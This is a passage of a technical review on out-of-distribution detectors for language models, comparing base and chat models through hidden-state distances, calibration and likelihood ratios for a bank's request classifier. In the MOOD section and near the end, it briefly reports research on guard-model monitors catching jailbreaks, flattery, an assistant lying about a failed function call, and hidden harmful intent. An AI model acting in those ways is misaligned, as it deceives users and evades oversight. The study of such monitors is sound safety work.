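A better account of when distance detectors work may require a closer look at the spread of the ID data. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) does this for image models, where the Mahalanobis detector can do well on one model and badly on another that seems very similar. Two properties of the ID vectors together predicted the detector's success: the number of directions in which the data varies locally, and how quickly the variation within each class falls off from its main directions to its minor ones. The method needs no OOD examples, so a deployer could use it to assess a model in advance.

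The same work also adjusts vector lengths with a setting $\beta$, where 0 leaves them unchanged and 1 scales them all to length 1, as KNN does. Choosing $\beta$ from the ID data often gave better results than either extreme. The two distance detectors differed on the request at (12, 0) because of vector length, so a similar adjustment might help with text, but none of the studies discussed here has tried it on a language model. A theoretical complication is that, as Schulte and Rügamer proved, common estimates of a representation's dimension do not track its true dimension across layers. An estimate could still be a useful predictor of detection, but it may be measuring something other than dimension.

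Other researchers question whether one vector is enough to represent a whole text. *AP-OOD* (2026) starts from a Mahalanobis detector that averages the vectors of all tokens, and replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. This could help with a long request in which only a few words show that the bank doesn't support it, because a plain average dilutes those words.

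*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned model with its likelihood under the original model. This method does not use class names.

Uppaal et al. and Liu et al. tested the standard detectors on unmodified models and then measured the effect of fine-tuning, but neither study includes a chat model. RoBERTa is an encoder, and LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and OPT appear only in their base versions, so any conclusion about chat models from these results is an inference. The best hint comes from the fine-tuning results, which show that further training can rearrange the hidden states and that the effect depends on the training objective. But fine-tuning on one list of classes is a much narrower change than training a model to hold conversations, and could easily affect the detectors differently.

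## Do hidden-state detectors still work after chat training?

Suppose the bank replaces its base model with the chat model that the same developer trained from it. It runs its ID examples through the new model, stores the new vectors and measures distances as before. Chat training may change how reliably unsupported requests lie further from the stored vectors than supported ones do. The change in AUROC measures this effect, provided the texts, layer, token position and type of detector stay the same.

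After chat training, the detector needs a new bank of stored vectors. Training could rotate every vector in the same way, which would make the old bank useless but keep the distances and angles between vectors the same. A detector refitted on the new vectors would then give the same scores as before.

Searches found no study that compares these detectors before and after chat training on text classification, though one may exist. Indirect evidence suggests that the middle layers keep most of the separation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text. There is much less evidence about the last layers at the final token of a templated input, where many detectors read the hidden state.

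### Reasons to expect either answer

A chat model must represent what a request is about in order to answer it. "What is in my bank accounts?" and "I would like to make a transfer" need different replies, so there is no obvious reason for chat training to erase the difference between their representations. Pretraining also uses far more text than chat training and probably builds most of the representation.

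*Structured but Silent* (2026) shows that chat models keep a good deal of this information. It trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of four instruction-tuned models, using 1,600 labelled queries, to sort queries into eight classes by the capabilities needed to answer them. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy ranged from 87.8% for the hardest class to 99.1% for the easiest. But a trained classifier can use even a weak direction if it separates the classes. A distance detector has no labelled OOD examples for identifying which directions matter, so a strong but irrelevant direction can hide a weak useful one.

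Detection may get worse after chat training because this training rewards good replies. The training loss is usually computed only on the assistant's words, and at the last token of the input the model predicts the first word of its reply. Many requests call for the same opening, such as "I can help with that". If the vectors at that position come to represent the opening more than the topic, those for supported and unsupported requests will move closer together.

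The RoBERTa results point the same way, since classification training damaged far-OOD detection. The title of *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) gives one explanation, and *Trust The Typical* (2026) calls the problem the "fine-tuning paradox". However, chat training differs considerably from classification training. It has no short list of classes to separate, it covers a huge range of requests, and it trains the model to continue text, like the generative fine-tuning that did LLaMA comparatively little harm.

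### How far chat training moves the hidden states

Several groups have compared the hidden states of base and chat models without running a detector on them. Their usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take $n$ texts, put their vectors from one model in the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from the other model in $Y$, and subtract the average vector from each. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

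where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two models arrange the texts in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other.

Chat training changes hidden states little, as measured by CKA. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned models layer by layer on questions from a social-bias test. CKA was at least 0.97 for the LLaMA and Gemma 3 models, and above 0.93 on average for Gemma 2 9B, whose two versions were the least similar. *PRISM* (2026) compared stages of training in three models, using 200 prompts from each of three sources: Wikipedia, web text and a set of maths problems. Reinforcement learning, often the last stage, left CKA above 0.998 at every layer. The stage before it, called mid-training in the paper, changed some models more than others.

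How much instruction tuning changes a model's activations depends on the input. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version and found similar activations on web text, but differences in the later layers on prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following. The paper suggests that later layers may do the processing that instruction tuning targets, while early layers handle basic parsing that both versions need. Another possibility it raises is that the developer trained only the later layers. A customer's request is closer to an IFEval prompt than to a web page, so the web-text result shouldn't reassure the bank much.

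*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) distinguishes text that a chat model wrote from text that it only read. For each of eight features, such as the model's uncertainty about the incoming token, the paper groups tokens by the feature's value and compares the groups' average vectors in a base model and its instruct version. On text that the instruct model had not written, the directions mostly agreed, with cosine similarities from 0.33 to 0.74 for seven features and 0.07 for the eighth. On the model's own text, the similarities were all negative, between −0.06 and −0.38, but CKA stayed at 0.79 or more for six features, so the pattern rotated but mostly kept its shape. These results are encouraging for a refitted distance detector, because customers' requests are text that the model only reads, and a rotation wouldn't hurt the detector anyway. The template's final marker is a harder case because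 it sits at the boundary between the text the model reads and the text it writes.

But a high CKA doesn't guarantee that detectors will still work after chat training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that average CKA was higher between randomly initialised models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), so a high value can come from the architecture alone. CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the texts' vectors vary most. Suppose a base model's vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and only the second separates balance requests from transfer requests. If chat training erased the second coordinate, CKA between the two models would still be 0.99995, but the AUROC of any detector would fall to 0.5.

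A deployer can choose which layer a detector uses. Like the Gemma comparison, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest changes in the later layers across all its models and tasks, though it studied fine-tuning on single tasks rather than chat training. The middle layers may also be better for detection even before chat training. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a detector on pretrained Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. At each layer, they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many, and keep the ten most active features. The detector learns from ID text which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next, and flags text with unusual transitions.

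In the 2B model, texts from the same domain shared the most features around the middle layers, and late-layer features were more specific to each input. An early version of the detector, which checked features against a list of those seen in ID text, had an average AUROC of 0.84 over 12 pairs of ID and OOD data. Checking pairs of features from adjacent layers raised this to 0.92. Performance dropped sharply on CLINC150 with the 2B model, and Shaheen and Mendelson suspect that the features are too coarse to tell 150 narrow intents apart. These results are for base models, but the method needs no fine-tuning of the language model, so repeating it on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 would take fairly little compute.

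### Separating the weights from the template

Comparing a detector's scores on a model before and after chat training could be misleading if only the chat model's inputs use a chat template, because either the weights or the template could explain a difference.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) faced this problem in studying a different behaviour, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. To find out whether chat training had created the mechanism behind it, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The base model has no chat template, so they gave it plain text to complete. They gave the instruct model prompts with the same phrasing but kept its template. The ten strongest early attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between tokens) had more than twice the effect in the instruct model,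 averaging 0.116 against 0.051. The phrasing can't explain this difference because it was the same for both models, but the template still could.

To separate the two causes, an experimenter can run both sets of weights on both kinds of input and refit the detector for each of the four combinations. The AUROCs below are invented to show how to read the result.

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
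| Base weights | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Chat weights | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Chat training lowers the AUROC by 0.02 on plain text and raises it by 0.08 with the chat template. The usual comparison is between the base model on plain text (top left, 0.90) and the chat model with the template (bottom right, 0.92), which would suggest that chat training hardly matters. The template hurts the base model and helps the chat model, which is plausible because only the chat model has learned what the template means. A bank that has already chosen a chat model may care only about the template results in the bottom row, but measuring the effect of chat training also requires the plain-text results in the top row.

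Two features of the chat template could distort the results. A base model may have seen the template's marker tokens rarely or never, so their vectors could be close to arbitrary. A third input format, with ordinary words such as "User:" and "Assistant:" in place of the markers, would show whether this matters. Some templates also insert a default system prompt. Since a prompt's wording can change the vectors, the experimenter should remove the system prompt or put the same words into all four inputs.

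The token position needs the most care because a templated input ends in a marker, so reading only the last token would change the position along with the format. Also recording the state at the end of the customer's sentence solves this, since the markers that follow can't affect it. If detection is good at the end of the sentence but poor at the final marker, the chat model still represents the topic and the detector is reading in the wrong place.

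### The closest base-and-chat pair

The closest work to a direct comparison is on hallucination, where a model gives a wrong answer as though it were right. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026; not the group that tested LLaMA) applies two OOD scores from image classification to language models. It treats each step of writing as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. The model produces a vector $z$ just before the output layer, which holds a weight vector $w_v$ for each token $v$. Let $\hat c$ be the token with the highest logit.

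The first score, NCI, measures how closely $z$ lines up with the weights of the top token. The second, fDBD, measures how far $z$ is from the boundaries at which another token would take over. Both originally need the average vector of the training data, which is out of reach for a language model. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits differ least, and for a Llama 3.2 model whose output layer has no bias terms, this point is simply the origin. The scores then reduce to

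$$s_{\text{NCI}} = \frac{w_{\hat c}\cdot z}{\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad s_{\text{fDBD}} = \frac{1}{|V|-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}\frac{(w_{\hat c}-w_c)\cdot z}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert},$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The detector averages the score over all the tokens of the answer and flags a low average as a likely hallucination.

Most of the tests use chat models, but an appendix repeats one on a base model. The task is CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. AUROC here measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The table includes two versions of Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), which tracks the hidden state from layer to layer, and perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer.

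| Score | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B base |
|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 0.682 | 0.627 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.627 |
| CoE-C | 0.588 | 0.512 |
| CoE-R | 0.471 | 0.476 |
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.591 |

Every score does better on the chat model except CoE-R, which is below chance on both. The same two scores perform best on both models. Chat training at least didn't remove the signal these scores use.

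It is less clear whether chat training strengthened the signal. The detector judges each model on that model's own answers, so the two columns are based on different sets of mistakes, and one model's mistakes may be easier to catch. The gap of 0.034 for NCI could also be chance, since an AUROC near 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.016 with 1,221 questions and a model that gets about 70% of them right. The gap of 0.055 for fDBD probably isn't chance. The researchers used the same system prompt for all their models, but they don't say whether the base model received it in a chat template.

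The task also differs from text classification. The test contains only ordinary questions that the model should answer, with no equivalent of an unlisted class. The scores use no stored ID examples, and they depend on the output layer as well as the hidden state. They are averages over a written chain of reasoning, whereas a classifier writes a class name of one or two tokens. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues acknowledge that the scores' advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

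### MOOD

The MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark consists of conversations with an AI assistant, but its tests include no off-the-shelf chat models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether OOD detection helps a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, catch kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training. Existing guard models have already been trained on most known kinds, so the researchers trained their own on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They started from six base models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion. The detector therefore runs on a base model with a safety classifier trained on top.

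Seven test sets contain failures absent from the training set, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help), extreme flattery and lying about a failed function call. The Mahalanobis detector fits a single Gaussian distribution to the final-layer vectors of safe training conversations and scores a new conversation by its distance from it. Feng and colleagues add this to the guard model's score with a weight $\lambda$:

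$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They choose the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The threshold flags only 1% of familiar safe conversations.

With Gemma 2 9B, the guard model alone caught 38.8% of the unfamiliar failures, averaged over the seven sets. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%, and adding a perplexity detector too raised it to 45.7%. (Another table in the same paper gives 43.1% and 44.8% for these two combinations.) An ensemble of five guard models caught 37.1%, no better than one. The gain from Mahalanobis distance varied widely between test sets. Detection rose from 46% to 65% for jailbreaks, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code. Even so, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard with both detectors caught 36.7%, about as much as the 32-billion-parameter guard alone, which caught 36.0%.

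A side experiment gives the most useful result on how further training affects a detector. The researchers ran the Mahalanobis detector on the vectors of the original Gemma 2 9B and on those of the guard model they had trained from it. They added each result to the same guard score, so the baseline is 38.8% in both cases.

| Vector for the conversation | Original base model | After guard training |
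|---|---|---|
| Last token | 39.4% | 44.8% |
| Average over tokens | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Maximum over tokens | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The base model's vectors added almost nothing. Guard training made the detector useful, but only at the last token, where the classifier was attached. Feng and colleagues explain that the training signal passes through that token, so its vector comes to hold more of the information the classifier needs. This is the opposite of the far-OOD result with RoBERTa, but the two tests have different goals. MOOD counts a detection as correct only if the conversation is unsafe, and guard training teaches the model about unsafe conversations. In a chat model, training can probably change the vector at one token position a great deal while leaving the average over all tokens nearly unchanged.

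MOOD also shows how much of the distance comes from the kind of text rather than its content. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, but 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set cut this false alarm rate to 7.6%, while detection of real failures stayed at 44.8%. A bank that wants to serve customers in a second language could probably do the same.

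Feng and colleagues also trained the same six base models to follow instructions, using a dataset of about 534,000 examples, but they used these versions only to give written ratings. Running the Mahalanobis detector on these versions too would have shown how one detector behaves before and after a large part of chat training. The task would still have been safety monitoring, which differs from intent classification because a request can be safe but entirely outside a bank's service.

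### Boundaries around a topic in 3B models

*Conversational Context Classification* (Pan, 2026) is closer to the bank's problem because its detector must identify when a conversation leaves its intended topic. Pan uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of a single class and classifies anything outside it as an outlier. He fits one boundary for each layer of Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, using 20 texts about machine learning or AI safety. He then sets the threshold with a second set of 20 texts, half of them off topic, and tests the detector on a third set of 20. For example, "What are the components of an LSTM cell?" counts as on topic, while a request for a margarita recipe counts as off topic.

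Pan reports very good results for several layers in both models, but only as plots. The test has only 20 texts, so one mistake changes the accuracy by five percentage points. It is also easy, because a recipe is plainly far-OOD for a set of questions about neural networks. Choosing the best of many layers makes that layer look better than it is. If a detector were right 80% of the time at each of Llama's 28 layers, and the layers' errors were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one layer got 19 or more of the 20 texts right. Real layers make similar errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The threshold also depends on labelled off-topic examples, which the detectors in the LLaMA and RoBERTa studies did not use.

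These are probably base models, though this isn't certain. Pan calls them "pre-trained" and never mentions an instruct version, and in both families the name without a suffix belongs to the base model. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) found that simple detectors such as KNN and one-class support vector machines did as well as deep-learning ones on vectors from LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral. They describe their models as pretrained ones "tailored for text embedding", so the results are hard to count as evidence about either plain base models or ordinary chat models. A name without a suffix doesn't always mean a base model, though. "Qwen2.5-3B" is a base model, but *Structured but Silent* lists "Qwen 3 8B" among its instruction-tuned models, because in the newer family the base version has the suffix.

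## Do probability and likelihood scores still work after chat training?

Chat training changes output probabilities directly, because its loss depends on the probabilities that the model gives to the assistant's words. The bank can refit a distance detector on the new hidden states, but it can't refit MSP or energy this way because they use no stored examples. If the chat model gives some class name a probability near 0.99 on every request, MSP loses most of its information, even if the hidden states still separate balance requests from transfer requests.

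*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers found a direction in the hidden states of base models that tracks confidence, then used it to steer the instruct versions. Steering changed the instruct models' stated confidence in all three model families, so chat training had not erased the direction. The paper suggests that instruct models may be overconfident because their output doesn't faithfully reflect this internal signal. The experiment was about confidence in answers, so it only indirectly supports the same conclusion for class scores.

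### Calibration before and after chat training

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy. Of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

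Suppose the bank's assistant is 90% confident on 100 requests and gets 80 right, then 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE, which is the average gap, is 0.05.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, reported that preference training harms calibration a year before OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) credits with the discovery. Anthropic's researchers tested a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns people's preferences between answers and the language model then learns to score well on it. The model looked very miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a single "temperature" of 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed the problem on several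 tasks. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature couldn't repair.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) give the clearest recent comparison of base and chat models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six base models and the chat models trained from them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They ran the chat models with and without the chat template, and measured confidence using the probabilities of the answer letters. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

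| Model | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Chat training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in every model, by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027, even though accuracy also went up. The increase ranged from modest in the larger Llama to severe in the smaller Gemma, which reached an ECE of 0.42. That Gemma model answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it would get about the same ECE if it gave its top answer a probability near 1 every time.

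The comparison covers three of the four combinations of weights and format, because nobody ran the base models with the template. The instructions also changed slightly along with the format. The template's effect is less consistent than training's. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead asked whether a proposed answer was correct and read the probability of "true", the template reduced the error in three of the six chat models and increased it in the other three.

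They also found that the chat models gave "true" a probability 0.158 higher on average when the proposed answer appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. So if the bank asks its assistant to check a class label, the label should go in the user's turn.

### Which part of chat training does the damage?

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models tend to be well calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Making its favoured answers slightly less probable on those questions would lower its next-token loss. A correction that simple should be easy to learn, so pretraining should already have made it. Instruction tuning on written examples uses the same loss, so the argument applies there too. It doesn't apply to preference training, which optimises a reward or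 a preference between two answers.

To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many instruct models were overconfident. In one set of related models from different stages of chat training, Mistral-7B and a version trained only on written examples were both better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

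*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B. Training on written examples reduced the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, made the model's confidence less reliable. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies one cause, which is that reward models tend to give confident answers high scores regardless of quality.

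*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training for high scores rewards guessing. Guessing would be a problem in an assistant that has to recognise when no class fits.

A deployer with access to the weights can correct much of this miscalibration with further fine-tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports that this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of preference-trained models from 14–20% to 2–7%.

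### Does poor calibration spoil detection?

A badly calibrated detector can still have a high AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If chat training only sharpened the probabilities, as lowering the temperature does, a two-class MSP detector would rank requests in the same order as before, and the bank would only need a new threshold.

With three classes, even simple sharpening can change how requests rank by MSP. Suppose request A's top logit is 1 above the second and 13 above the third, while request B's is 1.8 above both others. At a temperature of 2.5, A has an MSP of 0.60 and B has 0.51. At a temperature of 1, A has 0.73 and B has 0.75, so B looks more ID than A. The order changes because sharpening makes MSP depend more on the gap to the closest competing class and less on the number of competing classes.

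The evidence on ranking is mixed. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally made Llama-70B's log probabilities worse on both ECE and an area-under-the-curve measure. In *Know When You're Wrong*, training on written examples raised the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.806 to 0.879. In the hallucination test with Llama 3.2 described earlier, perplexity also separated right from wrong answers slightly better in the chat model than in the base model. None of these tests includes requests from an unlisted class, and searches found no test of MSP or energy on such requests before and after chat training.

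### When the reply starts with "Sure"

A second problem is that a chat model often writes a friendly opening before the class name. Liu and colleagues read class-name probabilities at the first output token, which made sense for a base model that they had fine-tuned to write the name immediately.

In an invented example, a chat model classifies a film review as "positive" or "negative". It gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 as the first token of its reply, "positive" 0.02 and "negative" 0.01. The higher raw class probability is 0.02, which suggests that the review is out-of-distribution. Renormalising the two class probabilities so that they add up to one raises it to 0.02/0.03 = 0.67.

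The raw maximum is the probability that the reply begins with the more likely class name. It depends on the model's style as well as how it classifies the review, and here style has the larger effect. The renormalised value is the probability of that class name given that the reply begins with one of the two. This removes the effect of "Sure", but it also discards the total probability of the class names, which might help to detect OOD text. For the input "Who was the first American in space?", the model might give "positive" a probability of 0.0002 and "negative" 0.0001. The renormalised value would again be 0.67, although both names are a hundred times less likely than they were for the review.

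The bank could use the total probability of the class names as a score of its own:

$$\log \sum_{c} p(c) = \log \sum_{c} e^{f_c} - \log \sum_{v} e^{f_v},$$

where $c$ runs over the class names and $v$ over the whole vocabulary. This is the energy score minus the same quantity for all tokens. It would catch the question about space, but it would also flag valid reviews whenever the model felt less like starting with a class name, so it has the same weakness as the raw maximum.

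Even when the first token of a reply matches a class name, it may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches option A but the model has chosen C. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the written answers of instruction-tuned models and found that the scores matched the text very poorly. The scores were also more sensitive than the written answers to the format of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that asking the model to start with the option letter does not reliably solve the problem.

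A deployer can instead prefill the reply, which means writing the start of the assistant's turn, such as "The sentiment is", and having the model continue from there. In the invented example, "positive" might then get 0.64 and "negative" 0.32. The raw maximum is now close to the renormalised value, which stays at 0.67, so the choice between them matters much less.

Prefilling has a drawback for OOD detection. Without it, the model might have answered the question about space with "Alan Shepard" or pointed out that the input wasn't a review. The forced opening rules out both replies and makes a class name likely even when neither class fits. Prefilling also doesn't fix overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues already started the assistant's turn with "Answer:" in their MMLU test, so friendly openings can't explain the errors in the table.

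### Comparing two likelihoods

A detector can avoid class names by scoring the request itself. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, uses two log-likelihoods, one from a model fine-tuned on ID text and one from the base model it came from.

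The detector starts from a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If ID texts come from a known distribution $p_{\text{in}}$ and OOD texts from a known distribution $p_{\text{out}}$, no test separates them better than one based on the ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The fine-tuned model can stand in for $p_{\text{in}}$. Nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, but OOD requests are usually still ordinary language, and a base model has learned roughly what ordinary language looks like. Taking logarithms gives

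$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{ft}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_t \log \frac{p_{\text{ft}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

A high score means that fine-tuning made the text more probable, so it looks ID. (The original formula has the ratio the other way up, with high scores for OOD text.)

The subtraction helps because the fine-tuned model's log-likelihood equals $\log p_{\text{base}}(x) + S(x)$, and the first term is usually far larger in magnitude. That term measures how easy the text is to predict as general language, while $S(x)$ measures how much fine-tuning on the task improves that prediction. Suppose the ID data consist of long newsgroup posts, and one post has a log-likelihood of −600 under the base model and −560 under the fine-tuned one. A short OOD sentence has log-likelihoods of −40 and −41 under the same two models. On the fine-tuned likelihood alone,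 the sentence looks much more ID because it has fewer tokens to predict. Subtracting the base log-likelihood gives +40 for the post and −1 for the sentence.

Zhang and colleagues saw this problem with 20 Newsgroups as ID and short film-review sentences as OOD. The likelihood from Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.008, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The ratio scored 1.000, both on these sentences and on full film reviews, which are long, so its success doesn't depend on the OOD texts being short.

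For near-OOD requests, they fine-tuned the same model on ID text without its class labels. ROSTD and SNIPS are datasets of requests to digital assistants.

| Dataset | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

The 13B model did no better on CLINC150, scoring 0.915. A Mahalanobis detector that used the class labels reached 0.982 on the same split. The researchers suggest that labels help more on CLINC150 because it has 150 intents, compared with five in-distribution intents in SNIPS. A bank that already has labelled requests would lose useful information by relying on the ratio alone.

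The ratio does badly when OOD text isn't ordinary language. With ordinary text messages as ID and spam as OOD, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.960, and the ratio had 0.866. Spammers misspell words to avoid filters, so the base model represents spam poorly. On the Enron emails, where the spam was presumably closer to normal prose, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.721 to 0.991.

### Short questions and generated answers

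Short questions contain few tokens for computing the ratio, so Zhang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write an answer. They then computed the ratio for the question, the answer, the two together, or the answer given the question. They tested Llama 2 models fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine. The table shows the AUROC with BoolQ, a set of general yes-or-no questions, as the OOD data.

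| 7B model and ID questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath, on MATH | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| law-chat, on CaseHOLD | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| medicine-chat, on PubMedQA | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the answer alone and report that its AUROC was always above 0.5, but their full results include an AUROC of 0.496 for the 13B mathematics model, with school-level maths problems as ID and reading-comprehension questions as OOD. Scoring the answer alone is the only version whose AUROC never falls far below 0.5, but it is never the best version for medicine-chat. A deployer would need OOD examples to pick the best version for a given model, although the method was meant to work without them.

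The reversals are probably related to what the fine-tuned models learned besides their subject. The "answer given question" ratio for law-chat had an AUROC of 0.0045 when the OOD data was PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Fine-tuning had therefore raised the probability of law-chat's answers more for everyday questions than for legal ones. If law-chat also learned a chatty style, long conversational answers would show this pattern. The study doesn't test this explanation.

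### The ratio in a general chat model

Many deployers have a base model and its general chat version but no model fine-tuned on their own requests. Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other is just as easy, but the result means something else. RLHF trains a model $\pi$ to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. The best possible solution satisfies

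$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, the ratio therefore ranks replies by their reward, or roughly by how much they resemble what chat training taught the assistant to write. The bank's classes appear nowhere in this formula. "I would like to make a transfer" and "What is in my bank accounts?" are both things that a customer would write, so there is little reason to expect different scores.

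The closest tests use the ratio to detect machine-written text, where resemblance to an assistant's reply is the signal researchers want. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied it without a prompt to text from several language models. With Llama-3.2-1B and its instruct version, the ratio separated machine-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.797 for the instruct model's likelihood alone. With Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.866 and 0.747.

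Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, gave the instruct model a prefix that presents the text as an AI assistant's answer to a user. With Llama-3-8B, the average AUROC over five test settings rose from 0.949 to 0.956. The prefix helped more when at most 1% of human texts could be wrongly flagged, raising the share of machine-written texts caught from 73% to 82%. But *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that current two-model detectors perform much worse on text a model wrote by following task instructions than on text it wrote by continuing a bare opening.

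We found no test of the chat-to-base ratio as an OOD detector for text classification. The results on machine-written text suggest it could be misleading. For example, a transfer request that a bank customer asked an AI system to draft might get a very different score from one she typed herself, even though both ask for something the bank supports.

Likelihoods can still contain information that is missing from a chat model's verdict. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) compared answers from a chat model secretly told to wish the user harm with answers from the same model without that instruction. Base-model likelihoods combined over 30 answers separated the two with an AUROC of 0.94, while the chat model scored 0.36 when asked which was which.

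A deployer could use the ratio with a chat model by fine-tuning a copy of the model on ID requests and subtracting the original model's log-likelihood from the copy's, with the same template for both. The effects of general chat training would then largely cancel, much as general predictability does in the base-model version. The bank would have to sum the log-likelihoods over the customer's words only, since the template's markers and the system prompt are the same for every request.

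## How does the prompt change a detector that reads the model's internals?

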